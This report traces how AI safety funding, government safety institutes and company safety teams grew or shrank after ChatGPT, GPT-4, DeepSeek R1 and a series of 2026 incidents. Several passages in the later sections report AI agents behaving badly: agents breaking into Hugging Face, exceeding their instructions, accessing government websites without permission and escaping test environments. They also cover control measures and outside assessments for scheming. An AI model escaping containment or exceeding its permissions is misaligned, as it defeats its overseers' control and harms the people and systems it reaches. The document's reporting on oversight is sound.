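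*Two Anthropics* (2026), a commentary on the company, points out that the similarity of these policies doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the others. All the companies faced the same regulatory pressure and might have written their policies anyway. Anthropic's founders also give much of the credit to Christiano, who discussed the idea with Amodei in late 2022 and then designed it outside the company so that rivals would be more willing to adopt it. ARC might therefore have achieved some of the same result without a new competitor. An earlier version of *Two Anthropics* adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic's practices as it becomes a serious threat to their revenue.

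The strongest part of Anthropic's case is the research it has paid for. It employed a team to study the inner workings of models for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and it published the results. Whether such work makes up for faster progress depends on how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of Anthropic. By the person-years calculation applied earlier to early releases, making up for the loss of one year out of ten would require a field about 11% larger, which a large employer of safety researchers could plausibly provide. Making up for one year out of three would require a field 50% larger, which would be much harder for a single company.

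## Government budgets and institutes after ChatGPT and GPT-4

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, no country had a public body for testing the most advanced AI models. Two years later, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each had one, and the European Union had an AI Office to supervise the companies that build such models. Ministers explained many of these decisions in speeches, policy papers and evidence to parliament, so their stated motives are easier to follow than those of most donors. Britain has the fullest record. ChatGPT probably led the British government to spend new money on AI, but ministers first presented the spending mainly as a way to help the country build and use the technology.

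### Laws and frameworks already under way

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The first draft regulated AI by its use, such as in hiring or border control, and placed no special duties on general-purpose models. National governments began adding such duties in 2022. The European Parliament went further in 2023, and the final law requires companies to assess their most powerful models for "systemic" risks. ChatGPT therefore influenced what the law covers, though Europe would have had an AI law anyway.

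In the United States, a law of January 2021 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI risks. The framework was therefore not a reaction to ChatGPT, although NIST published it in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 included a sentence about taking the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously, but it created no body to study that risk.

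### How Britain came to have a taskforce

In December 2022, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts, sent British ministers a memo about large language models. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) recounts that the council urged them to act quickly to build national capability. The council worried that a few large companies dominated the technology and that the longer Britain waited, the harder it would be to catch up. It also wanted somewhere to test models before people relied on them, and it warned about bias and false information but did not discuss human extinction.

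The UK government announced a taskforce on these models in a review of defence and foreign policy published on 13 March 2023, according to RUSI's *UK Integrated Review Refresh*. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, so that release can't have caused the taskforce, although ChatGPT's could have. The government later dated the announcement to April, when ministers allocated £100 million to the taskforce, and this makes it look as if the announcement came after GPT-4.

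The stated purpose of that money changed within two months. In April, the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described a body that would help Britain build capability in models such as ChatGPT faster, and presented the money as additional to £900 million for computing. By June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the same taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research". Ministers chose Hogarth, an investor, as its chair. He had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI".

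Between those two announcements, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street. Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, attributes the meeting to ChatGPT's "blockbuster release" six months earlier. The official statement listed existential threats among the risks the executives had discussed with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google earlier that month, and the one-sentence statement on extinction was published within a week of the meeting. Most likely, ChatGPT prompted ministers to spend money on AI, and warnings from prominent scientists and executives, some of them alarmed by GPT-4, then persuaded ministers to direct part of it towards safety.

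### What ministers and officials said moved them

Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A week later, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the decision in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

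Clifford's argument was mainly about future models. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and even their makers couldn't predict what those models would be able to do. He called the period "the calm before the storm". He also thought companies would test less carefully. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival in chatbots, but every month of testing would now keep a product from customers.

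On this account, GPT-4 mattered as part of a trend that officials expected to continue. Responding to a trend is more useful than being frightened into action by a shocking event, because it gives institutions time to prepare. Clifford was defending a project he had just finished, but his reasons were specific, and they match the agreement nine companies made with governments at the summit to allow tests before release.

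Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, wrote that "the release of ChatGPT was a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The paper gave the new institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances". Few organisations have an official purpose so directly concerned with capability shocks. The Sputnik comparison is ambiguous, though, because the 1957 Soviet satellite is best known for leading the United States to race harder.

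Prime Minister Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. In his speech that day, Sunak quoted the extinction statement, one of the warnings published that spring.

ChatGPT's release was not enough on its own to make governments act. Every government learned of it in the same few weeks, but only Britain quickly committed £100 million and called a summit. Sunak wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and the technology department he had created in February 2023 needed projects. Britain also had Google DeepMind's headquarters and a group of safety researchers and advisers with proposals. Kingdon's theory of policy windows explains the British response better than the size of the shock does.

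### Staff and money in Britain

| Date | Technical staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 1 researcher in the whole department | £100 million to start the taskforce |
| Early 2024 | 23 | A promise to continue the 2024–25 level each year to 2030 |
| 2026 | More than 100 | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October |

The first staff figure comes from the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, which found one specialist in frontier AI among the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants. The AI Safety Institute reported the second after almost eight months of work, and was then aiming to reach 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. The latest figure comes from the same institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

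McAleese's headcount also looks too low beside these numbers, since it included only 35 full-time equivalents for the British and American institutes together in September 2025. If Britain already had close to 100 technical staff by then, he missed most of them, and adding them would raise his total of about 600 technical researchers by about a tenth. Government hiring may therefore be the largest addition to technical safety work that anyone can connect to ChatGPT.

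Some of the institute's staff would have worked on AI safety anyway. The institute hired Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer, both of whom had worked at leading AI companies. Irving now leads Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. Governments and charities are competing for the same experienced researchers, so both can report growth when one person moves.

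The 2023 promise of annual funding required the institute to show that it still needed the money. When Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in 2024, it shelved £1.3 billion of their plans for computing but kept the institute.

Its budget is now set to rise. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, but gave no period for spending it. Spread over four years, the money would raise the institute's annual budget by £30 million, or about 45%. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple and then fall back. The same package included £165 million to protect against biological threats and £130 million for two programmes that use AI to defend computer networks. AI may worsen the dangers these sums address, but most of the money will probably go to people outside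 the AI safety field.

### Smaller budgets elsewhere

In London on 1 November 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and was impressed and alarmed. Reed added that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about. Biden's concern seems to have come partly from seeing what the new tools could do, although his staff had already been working on AI policy.

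Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. For 2025, the administration asked for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, much of it for the institute, but Congress never passed a regular budget for that year and extended 2024 spending levels instead. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was therefore spending roughly an eighth as much on its institute as Britain. American concern about AI had risen by 14 percentage points between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, so greater public concern does not by itself lead to more funding.

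The EU's AI Office began work in 2024. The European Commission planned to give it about 140 staff, but they also promote AI in industry and help to enforce the rest of the AI Act. McAleese tried to count only the staff relevant to AI safety and arrived at 50. The AI Act gives the office legal duties, which would make it harder to close than an institute that ministers created by announcement.

Other institutes are smaller. Japan opened one in February 2024 within an existing technology agency, and South Korea opened one inside a state electronics laboratory that November. Singapore gave the title of institute to a university centre on trustworthy technology that it had funded since 2022, so part of the institute existed before ChatGPT. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing power. Australia did not announce an institute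 until late 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding.

Most of these institutes opened within two years of ChatGPT's release, as the issue-attention cycle predicts. But several governments promised theirs at or after the Bletchley summit, and officials who had seen Britain start an institute could copy it without reacting to a capability shock themselves. The spread of institutes is therefore better evidence of one influential British decision than of six separate reactions to ChatGPT.

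### The word "safety" and the work behind it

On 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reports that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks to national security and on crime. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the change came amid controversy over whether Britain was losing interest in safety, days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

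Britain dropped some of the institute's work when it removed "safety" from the name in 2025. In 2023, DSIT had listed bias, privacy and psychological harm among the institute's concerns, but the 2025 announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the work continued, including tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and the AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute also created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Its staff has continued to grow.

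The change in America was greater. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's director left the following month. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He asked the centre to assess foreign AI systems and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

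Even so, the centre kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress did not make a separate cut when the name changed, because the extension of 2024 spending levels ran until September 2025. The American institute had never had much money, and it lost more of its original purpose than of its funding.

Both ministers renamed their institutes after elections and a wider political turn towards economic growth and national competition, not because AI had become less capable. The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, which suggests that officials in several countries found the word inconvenient.

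### Why governments acted in 2026

In 2026, politicians had more actual harm to cite. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). The White House also announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models that summer, but decided not to publish it. Officials may have been preparing the framework before the breach, so only the demands from Congress were clearly a response to it.

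Trump's largest announcement, the creation of a "Super Intelligence Force", did not rely on an incident or a particular model. In ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he says that the new body will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and will protect Americans' interests. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that it has four members, led by Jay Clayton. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that Trump had earlier ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The force is new government activity on AI, but it should not be counted as growth in AI safety because its stated aim is mostly competitive.

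Three international steps that autumn involved promises instead of budgets:

- In September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel suggests that incidents were a concern, although the wider aim was to manage a political rivalry.
- On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.
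- On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He was concerned with AI risks generally, and wanted independent oversight.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, more explicitly tied his warning about AI capabilities to a recent incident. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that he wanted an agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G20 in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he cited an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

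Burnham's evidence on capability came from the AI Security Institute, whose directors had written to him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI might improve faster than people's ability to control it. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) describes one of the measurements behind this view. The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and later models were improving faster still.

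That trend is not tied to a single release date, and few voters would have noticed it without an official warning. Ministers had founded the institute after one capability shock, and it gave a later prime minister a reason to act without another shock. Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts this kind of feedback, in which new institutions keep a subject on the agenda. But the institute's funding depends on showing a continued need for its work, so it has some interest in finding danger. The count of AI-assisted attacks is separate evidence because it comes from reports to another body, the National Cyber Security Centre.

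### A step in public funding, with some weaknesses

The increase in British government support for AI safety looks lasting. It came in 2023, has continued under three prime ministers from two parties, and may now be followed by a second increase. If it had been temporary, staff numbers would have fallen by now or some of the budget would have gone unused. The increase in the United States was much smaller, and the government changed what the money was for. Most other institutes are too new to judge whether their support will last.

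Charitable funding has been less steady than government funding. Open Philanthropy's technical grants roughly halved between 2021 and 2023 before surging in 2025, and FTX's money was gone within a year. Britain's £66 million a year, roughly $85 million, was almost twice what Open Philanthropy gave to technical research in 2024, and it did not depend on share prices or one donor's opinion of past grants. But government budgets are slower to expand, and each of these institutes receives far less than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

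Public bodies also change their purpose more easily than they close. A charity that lost interest in AI safety would stop paying for it, and its accounts would show the fall. The American institute's budget shows no such fall, even though its leaders now have different priorities. In 2026, Burnham moved Britain's institute to the Cabinet Office. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, a new AI Taskforce there will set overall strategy and pursue growth and better public services. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, but also to officials whose main task is to spread the use of AI.

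The British institute's greatest weakness is that it relies on companies' cooperation. DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that its research would depend on access to the companies' latest models, which they had agreed to provide voluntarily. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. More money would let the institute hire more testers, but it would not oblige either company to submit its models.

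## Staffing of safety teams at the leading AI companies since 2023

The companies that decide whether Britain's institute can test a model also compete with it for staff. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had somewhere between 20 and 80 safety researchers in total. By March 2026, they had about 370 full-time safety staff, according to one count. Safety hiring may therefore have kept up with the companies' rapid growth, but the two figures are probably based on different definitions, and OpenAI closed its best-known safety team during this period.

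### How many people work on safety

The 2023 figures come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which combines total staff numbers from LinkedIn with informed guesses about the size of each safety team. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a rough estimate for 2026 that also covers Elon Musk's xAI. According to the numbers behind that estimate, published in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of more than 11,000 employees work full time on safety, including about 200 at OpenAI and perhaps two or three at xAI. That leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

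| Company | All staff, 2023 | Safety researchers, 2023 | Safety staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | about 200 |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | about 170, with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | included in Anthropic's figure |
| Total | 3,154 | 20–80 | about 370 |

Taken at face value, these figures imply that the share of staff working on safety rose from somewhere between 0.6% and 2.5% in 2023 to 3.4% in 2026. Total staff grew about 3.5-fold, while safety staff grew at least 4.6-fold. This is surprising because Olson complains in the column that so few people work on safety.

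The rise may come from a looser definition of safety work. Olson's counting method isn't public, and "safety" can cover alignment research, policy work and the removal of abusive content. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as work to make large-scale accidents or misuse unlikely. If 50 of the 200 people counted at OpenAI met that definition, and everyone counted at the other companies did, the total would be about 220, or 2% of staff, which is within the 2023 range.

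LinkedIn is also a poor source for total staff numbers, because anyone can list a company as an employer. Press reports in November 2023 put OpenAI's workforce at about 770, far below the 1,268 on LinkedIn. Using the lower figure raises the top of the 2023 range for the share of staff working on safety to 3%, so that share may hardly have changed.

Growth under a single definition is better documented at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah and colleagues on its main existential risk team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. It had therefore nearly doubled in less than two years. McAleese's count of 30 safety researchers at the company, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, was probably too low.

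If Google DeepMind had 50 safety staff by March 2026, Anthropic had about 120, at least three times as many as in 2023. But their share of Anthropic's workforce has probably fallen. It was at least 6% in 2023, and 120 people would be less than 6% if the company had more than 2,000 employees.

The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety could also fall. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) describes the company's plan to expand to 8,000 employees, including specialists who help businesses use its tools. Mentat reports that this would nearly double OpenAI's workforce within the year. The company would then need almost 400 safety staff to keep the same share.

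### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, less than four months after it released GPT-4. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a large scale. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over the four years.

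OpenAI's Superalignment team was probably less a response to GPT-4 than its timing suggests, because it absorbed the existing alignment team and Jan Leike had worked on alignment there since early 2021. The main change was the promise of computing power. OpenAI did say, however, that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

That promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and its total tripled every year, a team given 20 units a year would have 20% of the total in the first year, about 7% in the second and less than 1% in the fourth. If the 20 units were instead spread evenly over all four years, the team's share would fall from 5% to less than 0.2%.

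In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips, although its use never came close to 20%. They also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. Some of these people may have had grievances, but Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

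In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Jan Leike, joined other board members in dismissing Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in mid-May, and OpenAI confirmed that week that it had dissolved the team, ten months into a four-year programme. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research.

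When US senators asked about the 20% that summer, OpenAI replied that the promise had always applied to safety work across the company, although the original announcement had tied it to superintelligence. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count computing power used to filter a chatbot's answers and keep its promise without giving any to the research Sutskever and Leike had planned.

### Departures and later closures at OpenAI

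Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team earlier that year, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained. Longterm Wiki puts the loss at 14 of about 30 safety researchers, probably from the same estimate. Kokotajlo had left because he no longer trusted the company, but departures are easy to check, so the number who left is more reliable than the number who stayed.

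Kokotajlo's figure is also a reason to doubt the 2026 count. If both were measuring the same thing, OpenAI's safety staff would have grown about twelvefold in nineteen months, from 16 people to 200. Some of that increase may come from hiring, but most of the 200 probably do work that Kokotajlo would not have counted.

After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed two smaller groups. In October 2024, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people and moved them to other jobs. That team had mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so disbanding it ended little technical research.

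After each closure, OpenAI said that people would continue their work in other teams. This can be sensible, because a safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may have more influence over it than one in a separate department. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint work with OpenAI on training models not to scheme against their developers, so alignment research continued after 2024.

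But a separate team can protect long-term research from product deadlines, and outsiders can see when its leaders quit or its budget shrinks. Once the staff are spread across the company, only managers know how much time those staff still spend on safety. Superalignment's closure was therefore a real loss of commitment, even if OpenAI now has more people working on safety in the broad sense.

### Why transfers look like growth

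Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after he left OpenAI and took up similar research. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, joined him there in August 2024 and stayed for about six months. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and Brundage each set up a nonprofit. Because these departures were largely moves within the field, the field lost fewer people than OpenAI did and grew by less than the number Anthropic hired.

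People also moved between companies, nonprofits and governments. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Others, such as Geoffrey Irving, left companies for government or nonprofits. More than 200 graduates of the MATS training programme now work at the three companies, government institutes or nonprofits such as Redwood. If they later move between these employers, a yearly count of any one employer's staff will record the move as hiring.

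Transfers distort spending figures even more than they distort headcounts. Suppose a nonprofit pays ten researchers $150,000 each. The *Overview* doubles salaries to cover other costs, which puts the nonprofit's spending on them at $3 million a year. If Anthropic then hires all ten, at the *Overview*'s estimate of about $600,000 per safety employee, recorded spending on them doubles to about $6 million a year, although the field has gained no researchers.

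If the nonprofit uses its $3 million to hire ten replacements, the number of researchers doubles, but spending triples to $9 million. The replacements would probably have less experience too.

Some of the extra money may still improve the research, because a company can give its staff access to unreleased models and far more computing power than most charities can afford. But a capability shock that makes AI companies richer also lets them outbid nonprofits for the same people, so spending on safety can rise before anyone new enters the field.

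### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

The next large changes at the companies came in the second half of 2026. Most followed incidents, though new capabilities also played a part.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run | An incident and evidence of a new capability |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incidents |
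| 28 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests before release, after the incidents |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have joined it as resident evaluators | Incidents, growing capability and public pledges |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four outside assessors | Incidents, Anthropic's example and a pledge to the White House |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments in August: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's rules tie safeguards to such thresholds, so the evidence about Astra could have led to a pause even without the break-in.

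The break-in seems to have shaped the response more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions for models under test. These changes are meant to stop a model from escaping during research. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Any staff included in that shift would increase the company's safety headcount without new hires.

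The pause delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched it and Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with his staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links the slowdown talks to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents that had broken out of test environments together. Siddiqui also reports that demand for Astra forced OpenAI to stop new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. A company short of computing power gives up less by slowing its training, so commercial pressure may have made caution easier.

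The September pause is easier to attribute because it began after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days.

During that pause, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was responding to a capability it had found in its own tests before the public saw it. But the company had just spent two months dealing with agents that ignored limits, so its researchers had good reason to be strict.

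The pauses led to more permanent changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that companies should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds controls on the training itself. The most advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Someone has to write the safety documents and monitor the models, so these rules should create work for safety staff even after the incidents that led to them are forgotten.

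### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a response to Amodei's. Both promises came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Rivalry between the companies therefore spread a measure that the attack had made urgent, much as Anthropic's "race to the top" theory predicts.

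Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the arrangement by saying that more powerful models need stronger safeguards and harder risk assessments, and that the company can't publish all of its evidence. It also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. But capability had been rising for years without such an arrangement, so the incidents and the political pressure that followed better explain why it began in October 2026.

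Six people from METR now work inside Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI's programme gives outsiders less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors, each with a limited task. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit without "employee-like"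 access. Transluce accepts no payment for the visit and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices and the work is valuable, but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

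Even Anthropic's arrangement depends on the company's goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison with banks is weak on authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks shared or government funding would be better.

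Assessors can have influence without legal powers. NPR reports that a METR assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development of new models, published on 5 November, prompted calls for regulation. Few outsiders could have measured the speedup on their own, and the finding gave politicians something specific to respond to.

For now, the new programmes add few people to AI safety work. The twelve people from METR and Apollo Research in the two largest teams already worked in the field, and METR has to divide its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI. The field will grow only if these nonprofits hire others to take over their assessors' previous work, but the companies are trying to recruit the same people.

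## Speeches and policy texts after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 is the capability shock most likely to have weakened governments' interest in AI safety. Within a month of its release on 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety, Vice-President JD Vance had criticised strict AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and Britain had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. But most of this shift had started earlier, and R1 also gave safety researchers a powerful model they could download and test.

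### How R1 worked and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its steps at length before it answers, checking them and sometimes starting again. OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but did not publish the training method.

DeepSeek did, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, logic and programming with answers that a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training program compared each answer's score with the rest:

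Advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones.

DeepSeek did not show the first version, R1-Zero, how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it increasingly went back over its own steps. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then trained a more readable version, R1, which scored 79.8%, and let anyone download it.

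The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* (2025) attributes the alarm mainly to R1 matching o1 at a fraction of the training cost. The widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million is for V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek calculated it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and the calculation also omits salaries and the price of buying the company's 2,048 chips. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

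DeepSeek probably reported the figure honestly, though it was incomplete. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that training it took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek may also have benefited from its rivals' spending, since it trained V3 on web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies that R1 copied those models' reasoning.

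On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost just under 17% of its value, or $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* reports that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and that DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. V3's cost had been public for a month by then, so the app and the publicity around R1 probably frightened investors more than the cost alone did.

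### Race framing before R1

Race framing, which describes AI mainly as a contest that a country or company must win, was common in Washington long before R1. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) traces it in Congress to 2016, when Senator Ted Cruz warned against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. Eighteen months before R1, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held *Commanding Heights* (2023), a hearing on how to keep America ahead in technology. In September 2025, a speaker in the U.S. House of Representatives made the same basic argument as Cruz, but compared the AI race to earlier contests over space and nuclear technology.

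Biden's officials pursued AI safety while competing with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They later worried that whichever country built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage.

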